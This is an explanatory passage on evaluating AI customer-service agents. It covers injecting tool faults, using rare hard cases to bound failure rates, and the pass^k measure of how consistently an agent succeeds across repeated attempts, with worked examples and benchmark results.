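Testers can create events that are missing from the record, as plant engineers do when they inject faults. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well as they did without the faults. Several were more sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions than to the tool failures, and a tester who considered only technical failures would not have tried rewording.

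Injected faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but its reply stated the correct amount, because the injector didn't change the reply. A judge could catch the fault from this mismatch. When a real agent ran the same desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded.

Using deliberately difficult cases can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 1% of refund requests involve a stolen card, and all the agent's dangerous failures occur in those. If the agent handles 3,000 stolen-card cases without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on the rate of such failures is 1 in 1,000 for that group, or 1 in 100,000 over all requests. Reaching the same limit with ordinary requests would take 300,000 cases. But the calculation depends on the 1% being right and on the other 99% of requests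 being harmless, and the shop's records may not be able to confirm either. The invented cases also have to resemble real ones closely enough that the agent treats them the same way.

Recent records help the test keep up with new fraud methods and with faults in the shop's new products. The agent changes too, and a count of clean cases applies only to the version tested. A new model could process the stored messages in days, but some of them would by then be almost two years old.

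### Running the same case several times

An agent may handle a case correctly once and fail on the next attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this called *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If testers run a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs:

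pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. For four attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six successes and 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The older measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 100% for k = 4 because only two runs failed. This measure suits a programmer who can test several answers and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one attempt.

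The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on each task, and another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The first agent's pass^4 score is 41%, and the second's is 80%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find out which tasks it fails and give those to people.

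In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. GPT-5 did better in Cao and colleagues' tests, passing 79% on a single attempt and 58% on all four attempts. When they also required it to follow the proper procedure every time, the 58% fell to 24%. Newer models are still inconsistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% all three times. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that consistency had improved little, even though accuracy had risen.

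The shop can measure pass^k in shadow mode by giving the candidate each message several times with its writes blocked. The score depends on the same grading as any other, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time gets full marks if the grading misses it. Repeating a message also doesn't widen coverage, so eight correct answers to the kettle complaint count only once towards the 300,000.
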